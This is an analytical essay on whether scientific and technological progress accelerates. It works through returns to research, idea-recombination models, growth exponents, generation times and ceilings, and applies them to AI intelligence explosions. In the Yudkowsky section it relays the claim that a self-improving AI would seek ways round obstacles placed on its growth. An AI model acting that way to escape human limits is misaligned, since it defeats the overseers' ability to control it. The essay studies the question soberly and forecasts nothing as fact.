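Measured by practical use, returns rose from Newton's mechanics to quantum mechanics, which is better than Manfred claimed. Newton's mechanics helped sailors find their longitude from tables of the Moon's position, which Britain's *Nautical Almanac* published from 1767, eighty years after the *Principia*. Electromagnetism became useful sooner and on a much larger scale. Michael Faraday discovered in 1831 that a moving magnet produces a current, and Edison's first power stations opened in 1882. Quantum mechanics led to the transistor in 1947 and the laser in 1960. No comparable product depends on the parts of the Standard Model that physicists added later.

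### The test on nineteenth-century science

The most direct evidence on returns in physics comes from *Rescher's Principle of Decreasing Marginal Returns of Scientific Research*, in which Wagner-Döbler tests Rescher's logarithmic law. As Cotton-Barratt describes it, the test compares the number of first-rate contributors to a field, which represents results, with the number of all contributors, which represents effort. The physics data come from an index to the *Catalogue of Scientific Papers*, an inventory of nineteenth-century journal articles. The index omits people who wrote only books, but Wagner-Döbler thought there were too few of them to matter.

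In mature fields, the number of first-rate contributors grew roughly as the logarithm of the total, as Rescher had predicted. In the early phases of a discipline, a square-root law fitted better, so that 100 contributors would include 10 first-rate ones, 400 would include 20, and 10,000 would include 100. Suppose a field follows the square-root law up to 400 contributors and then grows logarithmically, starting at the same rate. Each further doubling adds about seven first-rate contributors, so at 6,400 contributors the field has about 48 first-rate ones, compared with 80 under the square-root law.

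This supports about half of Manfred's claim. A square root is a power law, so returns in young fields do grow faster than the logarithm of effort. But those returns are not steady, since the first-rate share falls from one in ten to one in a hundred as the field grows from 100 people to 10,000.

Returns diminished similarly in physics and mathematics. This is a problem for Rescher's explanation that science runs up against the limits of its instruments, because mathematicians hardly used any. The slowdown was also confined to the best work. New formulas and theorems in mathematics showed constant or even increasing returns, a pattern Wagner-Döbler called scientific "mass production". In *Allometric Scaling in Scientific Fields*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2017) reported consistent results for routine output, finding that papers and citations follow power laws in the number of authors in physics,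 mathematics and economics.

The test counts people instead of discoveries. This is a weakness especially for the early phases, because historians remember founders. A field with 100 members may have ten famous ones partly because somebody had to be first to do the obvious things.

The data also end before quantum mechanics. Wagner-Döbler found that returns fluctuated strongly over time and concluded that progress comes in cycles, so a new theory might put an old discipline back into an early phase. The ages of Nobel laureates suggest that this happened in the 1920s. The economists Benjamin Jones and Bruce Weinberg analysed 525 prizes, 182 of them in physics (Kellogg School of Management, 2011). Over the twentieth century, scientists generally did their prize-winning work at older ages, but in physics, prize-winning work by young scientists became notably more common in the early decades.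 According to Scientific American, the quantum discoveries of the 1920s and 1930s were the exception to the trend towards older ages. Werner Heisenberg was 23 when he wrote the first paper on quantum mechanics. Newcomers had little to learn before reaching the frontier because the field had just started over.

### Combining ideas

The idea that "one thing leads to another" also has a mathematical version. If new ideas are combinations of old ones, every new idea increases the number of possible combinations, so progress might accelerate. The table shows how quickly the number of combinations grows, and how long a research team would need to try them all at 1,000 a year.

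| Ideas | Pairs | Time to try all pairs | Combinations of two or more | Time to try all combinations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 16 days | 1,013 | 1 year |
| 20 | 190 | 10 weeks | 1,048,555 | about 1,000 years |
| 30 | 435 | 5 months | 1,073,741,793 | about 1 million years |

Combining ideas only in pairs is enough for explosive growth if trying a pair takes no effort. If 1 percent of the existing pairs produce a new idea each year, 10 ideas become 20 in about eleven years, 40 five years after that, and 80 after another two and a half. The total would pass every finite number within about 21 years of the start.

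In *Recombinant Growth*, Weitzman (1998) built an economic model in which new ideas come from pairing existing ones, much as plant breeders cross existing varieties. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* explains that in this model two ideas yield a third only if researchers spend enough on the attempt and are lucky, as when Edison tried thousands of materials for a lamp filament. Weitzman concluded that the ultimate limit on growth is the capacity to turn possible ideas into usable ones. The supply of combinations soon exceeds that capacity by so much that, as Jones points out, it has essentially no effect on the growth rate.

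The biologist Stuart Kauffman's "theory of the adjacent possible" has a more explosive equation. The adjacent possible is everything that is one step away from what already exists. In its simplest form, which Cortês, Kauffman and colleagues (2022), in *The TAP equation*, analyse in detail, *M* things at one step become

*M*(1 − μ) + α(2^*M* − *M* − 1)

at the next, where μ is the share of existing things that disappear and α the share of possible combinations that come into being. If nothing disappears and every combination succeeds, 2 things become 3, then 7, then 127, then about 10³⁸.

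Growth explodes because each new item at least doubles the number of combinations, so the next item takes at most half as long to appear. Infinitely many items then fit into twice the time the first one took. The equation itself stays finite because it moves in steps that each add a finite number, but in continuous time it reaches infinity at a definite date. *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution* (2024) derives that date and shows that each extra item present at the start halves the wait.

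Almost nothing happens before the explosion. With two items and α at one in 10,000, this plateau lasts about 7,800 steps, and with ten items it lasts 20. Koppl, Devereaux and colleagues (2018) used a model of this kind to explain the Industrial Revolution as the sudden takeoff of a process that had run unchanged for at least 200,000 years. Cortês and colleagues also studied a version in which things can improve singly as well as in combination. That version grows exponentially at first and then explodes without warning. If the model were right, a long record of smooth exponential growth would not be evidence against a later explosion. But a model whose plateau can have any length fits almost any history, so the Industrial Revolution is a weak test of it.

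A deeper problem is that the equation counts the same combinations again at every step. Cortês and colleagues acknowledge this and show that correcting it makes little difference when every combination succeeds. When few succeed, the result depends on what α means. If all combinations work but take a long time to appear, the explosion is only delayed. If most are worthless and researchers need to test each one only once, progress can stop. Ten ideas have 1,013 combinations, which at a success rate of one in 10,000 yield a tenth of a new idea on average. For progress to continue, each new idea must open up at least one successful combination on average. That takes 14 existing ideas if combinations of any size can work, and 10,000 if only pairs can.

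Large combinations are surely less likely to succeed than small ones. Cortês and colleagues allow for this by dividing the chance of success by a fixed number for each extra ingredient. Starting with two items, the explosion comes at step 18 if that number is 10, at step 144 if it is 100, and at step 1,392 if it is 1,000. A larger divisor delays the explosion but doesn't prevent it, because the equation sets no limit on how many combinations the world can try in one step. The paper leaves for later work a version in which the number of inventors limits the number of inventions. That is the version that would apply to physics, because Weitzman's limit is of this kind.

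Testing a combination takes effort, and having more combinations to choose from does not reduce that effort. Suppose one combination in a million is valuable. Twenty ideas then yield about one valuable combination and thirty yield more than a thousand, but in either case a researcher who picks at random needs about a million trials per find. The number of finds grows in proportion to the number of trials, which gives Manfred's steady returns but no acceleration. If only the best find counts, returns can fall to the logarithmic rate derived earlier from repeated attempts. Returns rise only if researchers get better at guessing which combinations will work.

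The patent record fits the view that testing is the bottleneck. Jones cites evidence that the share of US patents based on a new combination of technologies rose from half in the 1800s to more than three quarters in recent decades. Klein (2015), in *Schumpeterian Recombination and Scientific Progress*, quotes another patent study, which found that new combinations keep appearing even though the flow of new building blocks has slowed considerably. Teng sees whether recombination crowds out fundamentally new ideas or keeps growth going as a central question about economic growth, but two centuries of patents show no sign of an explosion in either case.

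### Costlier instruments and late payoffs

In 1931 Ernest Lawrence's first cyclotron, 11 centimetres across and made from about 25 dollars' worth of materials, accelerated hydrogen ions to 80,000 electronvolts. The Large Hadron Collider is 27 kilometres around, cost roughly five billion dollars and accelerates each proton to nearly seven trillion electronvolts. Without adjusting for inflation or counting Lawrence's labour, cost rose about 200-million-fold and energy about 85-million-fold, so energy grew roughly in proportion to spending. Discoveries grew more slowly. The collider found the Higgs boson, the last missing piece of the Standard Model, in 2012, but found no particle outside the model in the following decade.

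In Scientific American's *Does Growing Time Lag for Nobels Portend End of Fundamental Discoveries*, John Horgan argues that physics has become a victim of its own success because it already describes reality so well. He allows one exception in recent decades, the discovery in the late 1990s that the expansion of the universe is accelerating. By 2018, at least five discoveries made since 1990 had won Nobel Prizes in physics alone: Bose-Einstein condensation in a gas, the accelerating expansion, neutrino oscillations, graphene and gravitational waves. This weakens another common piece of evidence, the claim by Collison and Nielsen, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Science is getting less bang for its buck* (2018), that just three discoveries made since 1990 had won Nobel Prizes.

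The usual answer to pessimism like Horgan's is that fundamental results take a long time to become useful. Einstein described stimulated emission, the process behind the laser, in 1917, and the first laser worked in 1960. General relativity had no practical use for decades, but without it satellite navigation would drift by about ten kilometres a day. Carl Anderson discovered the positron in 1932, and hospitals began to use positrons for medical scans in the 1970s.

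A fair comparison gives later discoveries the same 43 years that the laser took. Physicists at CERN discovered the W boson, which is responsible for some kinds of radioactive decay, in 1983, and 43 years later no product uses one. Such a product is unlikely soon, because a W boson lasts about 3 × 10⁻²⁵ seconds, too short a time to cross an atomic nucleus, and making one takes a giant accelerator. Positrons, by contrast, are easy to get from radioactive atoms and last until they meet an electron. Discoveries about things that are stable or easy to make often become useful long afterward, but high-energy physics now rarely finds such things.

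Work on the consequences of known laws still produces useful results, sometimes quickly. Giant magnetoresistance, a quantum effect in thin layers of metal, was discovered in 1988 and was in computer disk drives by 1997. Physics also helps other fields. Biologists used X-ray diffraction, which dates from 1912, to find the structure of proteins and DNA, and nuclear magnetic resonance, from the 1940s, became a standard tool of chemists. Such contributions may be part of the reason chemistry and medicine did better in the second half of the century while physics did worse, and a count of results within physics leaves them out.

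## Checking whether progress feeds back into itself

From 1660 to 1963, vacuum technology had returns well above logarithmic, but its progress never became self-accelerating because a better vacuum contributed very little to making the next one. Growth can feed itself only when capability supplies some of the effort that produces more capability. Even then, it may peter out. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a loop in which better AI speeds up the development of better AI need not lead to runaway growth, and that knowing the loop exists is not enough to predict the speed of growth, which depends on the returns inside the loop.

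### Loops that do all their own work

Let *C* be capability and *E* cumulative effort. In the simplest loop, a technology does all the research on itself and its yearly effort equals its capability, so d*E*/d*t* = *C*. Suppose *C* and *E* both start at 1.

Under logarithmic returns, *C* = 1 + ln *E*, where the 1 only sets the starting level. Each doubling of effort takes twice as much work as the one before but adds only 0.7 to capability, so each doubling soon takes nearly twice as long as the last. In the long run, capability grows roughly as the logarithm of time.

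Under a power law, *C* = *E*^*a*, where *a* is the returns parameter. Each doubling of effort again takes twice as much work, but capability has meanwhile risen by a factor of 2^*a*, so the doubling takes 2^(1−*a*) times as long as the one before. That factor is 1.62 for *a* = 0.3, 1.23 for 0.7, exactly 1 for *a* = 1, and 0.87 for 1.2. Unless *a* is exactly 1, the solution is

*C* = [1 + (1 − *a*)*t*]^(*a*/(1−*a*))

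and for *a* = 1 it is *C* = *e*^*t*. The table gives the capability reached in each case.

| Years | Logarithmic | *a* = 0.3 | *a* = 0.7 | *a* = 1 | *a* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.9 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 2.6 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 7.4 | 21 |
| 4 | 3.4 | 1.8 | 6.3 | 55 | 15,600 |
| 10 | 4.6 | 2.4 | 25 | 22,000 | infinite at year 5 |

Every column except the first has super-logarithmic returns, but growth is exponential or faster only in the last two. With *a* = 0.3, the loop stays behind the logarithmic one for nearly 200 years, and its yearly gains shrink from 0.26 in the first year to 0.09 in the tenth.

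For *a* below 1, capability eventually grows as *t*^(*a*/(1−*a*)), so yearly gains rise only if *a* is above ½. At exactly ½ they stay the same. With *a* = 0.7, yearly gains rise from 0.8 in the first year to 4.2 in the tenth, which looks like acceleration on an ordinary graph, but the percentage growth rate falls from 84% to 20%. The percentage rate keeps rising only if *a* is above 1. In this model, capability then becomes infinite 1/(*a* − 1) years after the start.

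Money, the first of Manfred's counterexamples, has *a* = 1. An investor who earns 5 percent a year and reinvests all of it doubles a fortune in 14 years, whether it began as a thousand dollars or a million. Reinvesting only half the income stretches the doubling time to 28 years, but growth is still exponential. For growth to accelerate, the percentage return would have to rise with wealth. If it rose by a tenth with every doubling (5 percent, then 5.5, then 6.05), each doubling would take 1/1.1 times as long as the last, and the fortune would become infinite after about 154 years. In practice, percentage returns often fall as wealth grows, because large investors run out of good things to buy. So money does no better than the steady exponential growth that rwallace predicted.

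### When people supply part of the effort

Most technologies do only a little of the work of improving themselves, and people do the rest. The steepest loop in the table has *a* = 1.2. If people contribute one unit of effort a year to that loop and the technology contributes only a hundredth of its capability, then d*E*/d*t* = 1 + 0.01*C*. The technology is doing half of each year's work only after 32 years, and capability becomes infinite after 242 years instead of 5. An observer would hardly notice the loop for the first decade or two.

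The result changes again if the outside effort grows exponentially, as research effort has in many fields. With *a* below 1, people's contribution then outgrows the technology's. If people's effort rises by 5 percent a year and *a* is 0.7, capability settles into growth of 3.5 percent a year while the technology's share of the work shrinks towards zero. Any other value of *a* below 1 also gives exponential growth, but at a different rate. This weakens Yudkowsky's 2008 argument that steady progress would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. The argument holds for a closed loop, but when people's effort grows exponentially, progress can be steady without that exact strength of diminishing returns.

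Computer chips were the main case in dispute. Engineers use each generation of computers to design the next, and *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) still cites chip-design tools as an earlier example of a feedback loop. rwallace took the steady exponential improvement in chips as evidence that recursive self-improvement does not accelerate. Another commenter, JGWeissman, replied that the recursion was weak because the bottleneck was outside the part being improved. A third, saturn, argued that the slowest step still ran on human brains unless Intel's engineers did nothing but press a button marked "make a new CPU design".

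Both accounts fit the same straight line, so we can't tell from the growth record which is right. If people did nearly all the work that mattered, the earlier estimate of about five for the returns parameter stands, and the steady growth came from the steady hiring of researchers. If computers did most of it, total effort may have doubled as often as transistor counts did, which would make the returns parameter about one and the loop exponential by itself. If machines took over the remaining human work, growth would become singular on the first account but stay exponential on the second.

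We therefore need evidence about which input was scarce. A commenter, soreff, who worked on chip-design software, said that the software's running time was a major bottleneck, which supports rwallace. Douglas Knight objected that if designers depended on the speed of single processors, progress in transistor density should have faltered when clock speeds stopped rising in the mid-2000s. If they could instead split the work among many processors, they should have done so long before. Density kept rising, so computer speed probably did not determine the pace of the whole process.

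rwallace's last defence was that some bottleneck will always lie outside the loop, since even a perfect designer needs data from the real world. JGWeissman granted the limit but thought a machine could surpass people well before reaching it, because people collect data far more slowly than physics allows and do not draw every conclusion from what they have. On balance JGWeissman had the better of the exchange. Chips have never been a closed loop, so their steady growth is poor evidence about what a closed loop would do.

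### Growth exponents

Economists usually describe such loops by how fast capability grows at each level of capability, and write capability as *A*:

d*A*/d*t* = *kA*^*r*

Here *k* sets the pace and *r* is the growth exponent. If *r* is 1, doubling *A* doubles the yearly gain.

| Growth exponent *r* | How *A* grows with time |
|---|---|
| −1 | as the square root of time |
| 0 | linearly |
| ½ | as the square of time |
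| 1 | exponentially |
| 2 | as 1/(*t*\* − *t*), infinite at the date *t*\* |

For the closed loop described above, *r* = 2 − 1/*a*, so returns parameters (*a*) of 0.3, 0.7, 1 and 1.2 give growth exponents (*r*) of about −1.3, 0.6, 1 and 1.2.

Research adds two complications, and an equation that the economist Charles Jones proposed in 1995 includes both:

d*A*/d*t* = *δL*^*λ* *A*^(1−*β*)

*L* is the number of researchers and *δ* the productivity of each. The exponent *λ*, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated work. If *λ* is ½, twice as many researchers working at the same time achieve only 1.41 times as much. The exponent *β* measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, as in the estimates by Bloom and colleagues. If the number of researchers is fixed and *β* is above zero, growth under the equation is slower than exponential. Jones attributed the exponential growth of real economies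 to a growing population, which better technology had made possible.

Recent work on AI includes this feedback by assuming that software does the research. If *A* is the efficiency with which AI turns computing power into research, the amount of research labour *L* is computing power multiplied by *A*. With computing power fixed, *L*^*λ* is proportional to *A*^*λ*, and the equation becomes d*A*/d*t* = constant × *A*^(1+*λ*−*β*). The growth exponent is 1 + *λ* − *β*, which is above 1 whenever *λ* is larger than *β*. With *λ* = 0.6 and *β* = 0.4, the exponent is 1.2 and *A* becomes infinite in a finite time. If the two values are swapped, the exponent is 0.8 and the percentage growth rate keeps falling.

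The returns parameter in the same model is *λ*/*β*, or 1.5 and 0.67 in these two examples. It is always on the same side of 1 as the growth exponent, but the numbers differ, and the literature calls both of them "*r*". *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses "*r*" for the growth exponent, while Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson's earlier work uses it for the returns parameter. Confusing the two can greatly change the predicted growth. If *λ* is 1, an "*r*" of 0.5 means growth as the square of time if it is the growth exponent, but only linear growth if it is the returns parameter.

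The table applies the formula to the estimates by Bloom and colleagues, with *λ* = 1, as if each of these technologies did all its own research. (No farm does, of course.)

| Output | Returns parameter | Growth exponent | Growth in a closed loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 5 | 1.8 | singular |
| Sales of listed US firms | 1 | 1 | exponential |
| Productivity of US agriculture | 0.6 | 0.4 | as *t*^1.7 |
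| Productivity of the whole US economy | 0.4 | −0.5 | as *t*^0.7 |

Historical growth rates fix only the ratio *λ*/*β*, so a lower *λ* would change the growth exponents without moving any of them across 1. Returns are therefore far too low for an explosion in the economy as a whole, but more than high enough in chips. The conclusion about chips assumes that the feedback loop closes and that the estimate is based on the right measure of effort.

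This model leaves out intelligence. Doubling *A* lets an AI system do twice as much research with the same computing power, but doesn't give it better ideas. The model is arguably a lower bound, because researchers could also use the AI's research labour to make the system more intelligent. The model also omits the money that better AI earns, which could buy more computing power. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models such economic feedback, but leaves for future work an estimate of whether it is strong enough for acceleration to sustain itself.

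### Solomonoff's model of 1985

The idea that machine labour could speed up the progress that produces it is older than Jones's equation. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, noted that the cost of computing had been halving about every four years, and assumed that the rate of improvement was proportional to the size of the computer science community. Once there were as many artificial researchers as human ones, the community would have doubled and the halving time would drop to two years.

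His model has two equations:

d*c*/d*t* = *Rx*

d(ln *x*)/d*t* = 0.173*c*

The size of the community is *c*, which starts at 1 with only humans in it. *R* is the yearly spending on artificial researchers, and *x* is the computing power a dollar buys, also starting at 1. The number 0.173 makes *x* double every four years if *c* stays at 1. With *R* = 1, a year's spending at the starting price buys as much research capacity as the whole human community has, and *c* becomes infinite after about 4½ years. With a tenth of that spending it takes about 11 years. With a hundredth it takes about 21, only some 17 years longer than with the full budget, because the falling price of computing soon makes up for the lower spending.

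Solomonoff took the infinity as a sign that the equations would break down, but thought that growth by a factor of at least 100 within the 11 years was very likely. He added in an afterthought that he may have been too pessimistic about coordination, since the parts of one large machine can share all their information, while scientists have to talk to each other. In Jones's terms, that would mean a *λ* above 1.

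In a simpler version of the model, AI does all the work of improving computers, and the first doubling of computing speed takes two years. The AI researchers then run twice as fast, so the second doubling takes one year, the third takes six months, and so on, with computing speed reaching infinity after four years.

This version assumes that every doubling takes the same amount of work, which is false for chips, but correcting this makes little difference. With a returns parameter of five, each doubling takes about 15 percent more work than the last, and the infinity comes after 4.7 years instead of 4. The more serious problem is that other steps besides thinking take time. Researchers who run a thousand times faster still have to wait for somebody to build the factory for the next chip.

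### Faster than exponential without reaching infinity

In the equation with *A*^*r*, all growth faster than exponential is singular. The philosopher Toby Ord shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this comes from the choice of formula. He replaces *kA*^*r* with any function *f*(*A*) that gives the speed of growth at each level. When capability is at level *A*, one more unit takes about 1/*f*(*A*) years, so the time to climb from the starting level *A*₀ to infinity is

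*t*\* = ∫ d*A*/*f*(*A*), taken from *A*₀ to infinity.

If this total is finite, growth is singular. Ord calls this the blow-up condition. The speed must also stay above zero at every level of capability, since otherwise it gets stuck at the level where the speed reaches zero.

Doubling times make the condition easier to see. In suitable units, and approximately, successive doublings take these times:

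| Speed of growth *f*(*A*) | Time for each doubling | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| *A* | 1, 1, 1, 1, ... | infinite |
| *A* log *A* | 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ... | infinite |
| *A* (log *A*)² | 1, 1/4, 1/9, 1/16, ... | about 1.6 |

In the middle row the percentage growth rate rises without limit, so growth is super-exponential. But the total time the doublings take, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ..., eventually passes every finite number, so capability is finite at every date. It grows as a double exponential, *e* raised to the power *e*^*t*, and doubles a million times in about 14 units of time.

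This could happen if *A* is the number of AI researchers and each one's output rises with the logarithm of their number, because they learn a little from each other. The inventor Ray Kurzweil preferred this form because he could not see how a finite world would produce infinite knowledge. Ord considers this case narrow, because duplicated work or harder ideas would easily push growth below it. He thinks super-exponential growth without a singularity is much more likely to come from how long the loop takes.

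### Generation time

A feedback loop acts in steps because each trip round it takes time. When a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker from 30 metres away, the howl grows in jumps about a tenth of a second apart, because the sound takes that long to cross the gap. Likewise, an AI system can't contribute to research until someone has trained and deployed it. The time one trip takes is called the generation time. For AI, it ranges from seconds, for an agent that rewrites its own instructions, to decades, for a successor to today's chip-printing machines. Forethought's *three types of intelligence explosion* puts the shortest delays in software, which requires training new models, and the longest in chip production, which requires building new factories.

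Singular growth is impossible if the generation time is fixed, however large the gains are. Suppose that each year a system adds the square of its present capability. Starting from 1, it reaches 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, about 3.3 million. By the fifth year it is doubling roughly every month, and the doubling time keeps shrinking towards zero. But capability is still finite at any given date, because only finitely many steps fit before it and each adds a finite amount. The same rule in continuous time, d*A*/d*t* = *A*², would reach infinity after one year.

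Ord's theorem states exactly when a loop of this kind has a singularity. It has one if, and only if, both of these conditions hold:

1. The generation times add up to a finite total, so that infinitely many trips fit into a finite time. Ord calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher's paradoxes.
2. The gains add up to infinity, so that capability passes every finite level. This is the boundlessness condition.

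Both are necessary, because the total gain stays finite if the gains shrink too fast, even over infinitely many trips, and enormous gains cannot make up for too few trips. The second condition is easy to meet. If the generation time starts at one year and halves with each trip, adding one unit per trip is enough to reach infinity after two years. The first is much harder. Generation times of 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on shrink fast enough, but 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on shrink too slowly. The roboticist Hans Moravec had found nearly the same threshold for self-improving computers. For example, it would be enough for the *n*th generation to run *n*² times as fast as the first, but not *n* times as fast.

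Ord illustrates the theorem with a pair of loops. In the first, the *n*th trip takes 1/*n* units of time and multiplies capability by 2^*A*, where *A* is current capability. In the second, the *n*th trip takes 1/*n*^1.01 units and adds only 1/*n*. Only the second loop has a singularity, which it reaches after about 100 units of time. But if both start at 1, then after four trips, or about two units of time, the first has reached a number with 620 digits and the second has reached about 3. Whether a curve has a singularity depends on how it ends, so it is a poor guide to which process gets further by any date that people care about.

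Generation times surely have a minimum, which alone rules out a true singularity. Suppose a system improves by 10 percent per trip, and the first trip takes a year and each later one is 10 percent shorter. Without a minimum, capability would become infinite after exactly ten years. If no trip can take less than a month, capability follows the same path for a little over nine years, rising about tenfold. It then grows exponentially, roughly tripling every year, until it nears some ceiling. The acceleration in the first nine years was real, but extrapolating it would have wrongly predicted infinite capability within the following year.

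### Yudkowsky on reinvestment

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asked how much a mind gains by using thought to improve its own ability to think. He introduced the question with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron in a reactor leads to an average of *k* new neutrons. The reaction dies away if *k* is below 1 and grows exponentially if *k* is above 1. Fermi's reactor ran at *k* = 1.0006, and its neutron count doubled every two minutes.

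The reactor also shows how the speed of growth depends on generation time. At that value of *k*, a doubling takes about 1,155 generations, so a generation lasted a tenth of a second on average. It lasted that long only because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons emerge late, from the decay of fission products, and the reaction could not sustain itself without them. If the prompt neutrons, which emerge almost immediately, had been enough to bring *k* to 1.0006 on their own, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second, which is 1,200 times faster for the same gain per generation.

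Yudkowsky set out three positions on machine intelligence. In the first, *k* is below 1 and the process dies out, because most problems need exponentially more computing for each equal gain. An AI that invests an amount of work *w* gets back log *w*, and reinvesting that gives log(*w* + log *w*), which is hardly more. If *w* is 1,000, the first return is 6.908 and the second is 6.915. In the second position, which he attributed roughly to Hanson, *k* is slightly above 1. AI joins a world economy that already grows exponentially, and it gradually raises the economy's growth rate. In the third, which Yudkowsky defended, *k* is far above 1.

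His main argument for the third is that people could not use the compounding gains from farming, science and computers to give themselves larger brains, faster neurons or better low-level mental algorithms. An AI could use its gains to improve its equivalents of all these, so its growth should be sharply steeper than any in human history. It would also look for ways round obstacles, unlike a pile of uranium, which does not push out a rod that absorbs its neutrons.

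This is a good reason to expect that past growth underestimates what a closed loop would do, but it does not establish that the returns are high enough. If improving a mind had a returns parameter of 0.3, an AI's progress would still slow down even if it did all its own research, as in the first table. Yudkowsky also uses human evolution to support the third position, and he presented the size of the returns as an open problem. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom he quotes, similarly described the crucial assumption as being that a given increase in a system's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. If the increases are equal in percentage terms and each generation takes the same time, growth is only exponential. For the growth rate to rise, generations have to get shorter or each percentage gain has to be larger than the last.

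### Why a few months of data cannot settle it

A rising growth rate implies a singularity under the equation with *A*^*r*, but not in general. Suppose some measure of AI capability grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third. If the rate keeps rising by ten points a month, capability grows roughly as *e*^(*t*²/20), with *t* in months, which is finite at every date.

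An analyst who fitted *A*^*r* to this curve would wrongly predict that capability will become infinite at a definite time. The fitted growth exponent is always above 1, though it falls from 1.72 when capability has doubled to 1.07 when it has risen a thousandfold. The predicted time left until infinity always equals the time since the start, so after four months the analyst would expect infinity in month 8, and after ten months in month 20.

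A growth exponent below 1 today does not rule out a singularity, because the blow-up condition depends on the whole course of growth, and faster growth later can make up for slow growth now. Kauffman's equation for combining ideas, for example, has a long plateau before it explodes.

Even if the power-law formula were right, small errors in the exponent would greatly change its long-run predictions. Three systems that each start out doubling once a year, with growth exponents of 0.95, 1 and 1.05, would grow by factors of 24, 32 and 45 in five years. Those results might be too close to distinguish with a rough measure of capability. After 29 years, the first would have grown about a millionfold and the second about 500-millionfold, while the third would have become infinite.

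Ord concludes that a measured exponent above 1 is only weak evidence for an explosion, and that one below 1 is only weak evidence against it. He recommends also tracking whether the exponent is rising or falling and how much further the generation time can shrink, and he suggests that governments might require AI companies to report their generation times. AI progress could be unmanageable even without a singularity. If automation made research run ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old rate.

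## Finding where an acceleration stops

No feedback loop in the real world grows for ever, so a forecast needs some idea of where the growth will end. The growth record often can't supply it, and the logistic curve shows why. Its percentage growth rate, *r*(1 − *N*/*K*), falls towards zero as the size *N* nears the ceiling *K*, and a population that starts at *N*₀ reaches

*N* = *K* / [1 + (*K*/*N*₀ − 1)*e*^(−*rt*)]

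after *t* years. While *N* is a small fraction of *K*, the growth rate stays close to *r* and the curve is almost exponential, whatever the ceiling. The table follows two populations that both start at 1 and would double every year if they had unlimited room.

| Year | Ceiling 1,000 | Ceiling 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 15.8 | 16.0 |
| 6 | 60 | 64 |
| 8 | 204 | 250 |
| 10 | 506 | 929 |
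| 12 | 804 | 2,906 |
| 16 | 985 | 8,676 |

After six years and nearly six doublings, the two populations differ by about 5 percent, which is less than the error in many historical records.

An analyst can do a little better by plotting the percentage growth rate against the size of the population. For a logistic curve, the plot is a straight line that reaches zero at the ceiling. By year 6, the population with the lower ceiling has lost 6 percent of its original growth rate. If the analyst's estimate of that loss is off by five percentage points either way, the estimated ceiling could be anything from about 550 to 5,900. In year 10, the same error gives a range of 910 to 1,110, but by then the population can double only once more.

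It is easier to estimate when an acceleration will stop than how high the ceiling is. If a quantity doubles every year, raising its ceiling tenfold delays the halfway point by only 3.3 years, because a tenfold rise takes 3.3 doublings. The delay is even shorter if growth is super-exponential. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord notes that a hyperbola will probably stop fitting sooner than an exponential would, though not necessarily at a lower level.

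Real growth may also slow in a different way than the logistic equation assumes. Ord writes the general case as d*A*/d*t* = *f*(*A*) − *g*(*A*), where the drag *g* is negligible at first and growth stops at the level of *A* where *g* equals *f*. The drag may come from running out of things to improve or from the difficulty of managing a larger and more complicated system. In the second case, growth can stop far below the best achievable level.

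### When one curve follows another

A new method can go beyond the limit of an old one. In 1939 a piston-engined Messerschmitt set a world speed record of 755 kilometres an hour. Propellers lose efficiency as their tips approach the speed of sound, and no piston-engined aircraft beat that record for thirty years. Jets don't have this problem, and a British one reached 976 kilometres an hour in 1945. An American spy plane, the SR-71, reached 3,530 in 1976, and nobody has broken that record in the fifty years since.

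The line that runs over the tops of such successive curves is called the envelope. It keeps rising only if somebody finds a method with a higher ceiling and develops it, often while the new method is still worse than the old one. For the envelope to grow exponentially, new methods must arrive at regular intervals and raise the ceiling by the same factor each time. If each ceiling is ten times the last and a new method takes over every ten years, capability grows by 26 percent a year in the long run. If a new method takes over only every twenty years, growth drops to 12 percent a year. Growth accelerates only if new methods take over at shorter and shorter intervals, or if each one raises the ceiling by a larger factor than the one before.

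Nothing guarantees either. Vacuum engineers made progress for a century by switching to new kinds of pump, then reached a plateau because the remaining gas came out of the chamber's steel walls. Whether progress can resume after a plateau depends on what sets the ceiling. Ord distinguishes the best that a given kind of chip or algorithm can do from the limits that physics and the energy supply impose. A new method can get past the first kind of limit, so showing that today's method is nearly exhausted is only weak evidence that the whole field is, unless no replacement is in sight.

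### Limits on the pace

A ceiling on the level makes growth plateau. A floor on generation time turns growth into a faster exponential, as in the earlier example where no trip round the loop could take less than a month. If each trip adds a fixed amount instead of a fixed percentage, growth becomes linear. Ord thinks an AI that improves itself could well reach the floor first and the ceiling later.

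Growth can also run into a part of the process that does not improve. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made this argument in 1967 about machines that split a job among many processors. If a share *p* of the work runs *s* times as fast and the rest runs as before, the whole job runs

1 / [(1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*]

times as fast. This is Amdahl's law.

| Share of the work that speeds up | That share runs 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Infinitely fast |
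|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 95% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

Speeding up 5 percent of the work without limit makes the whole job about 5 percent faster, while speeding up 95 percent makes it 20 times faster. In a feedback loop, the part that can't be sped up also sets a minimum generation time, which is the time one trip around the loop takes. If a trip takes a year and 5 percent of that year is waiting that nobody can shorten, each trip must take at least about 18 days.

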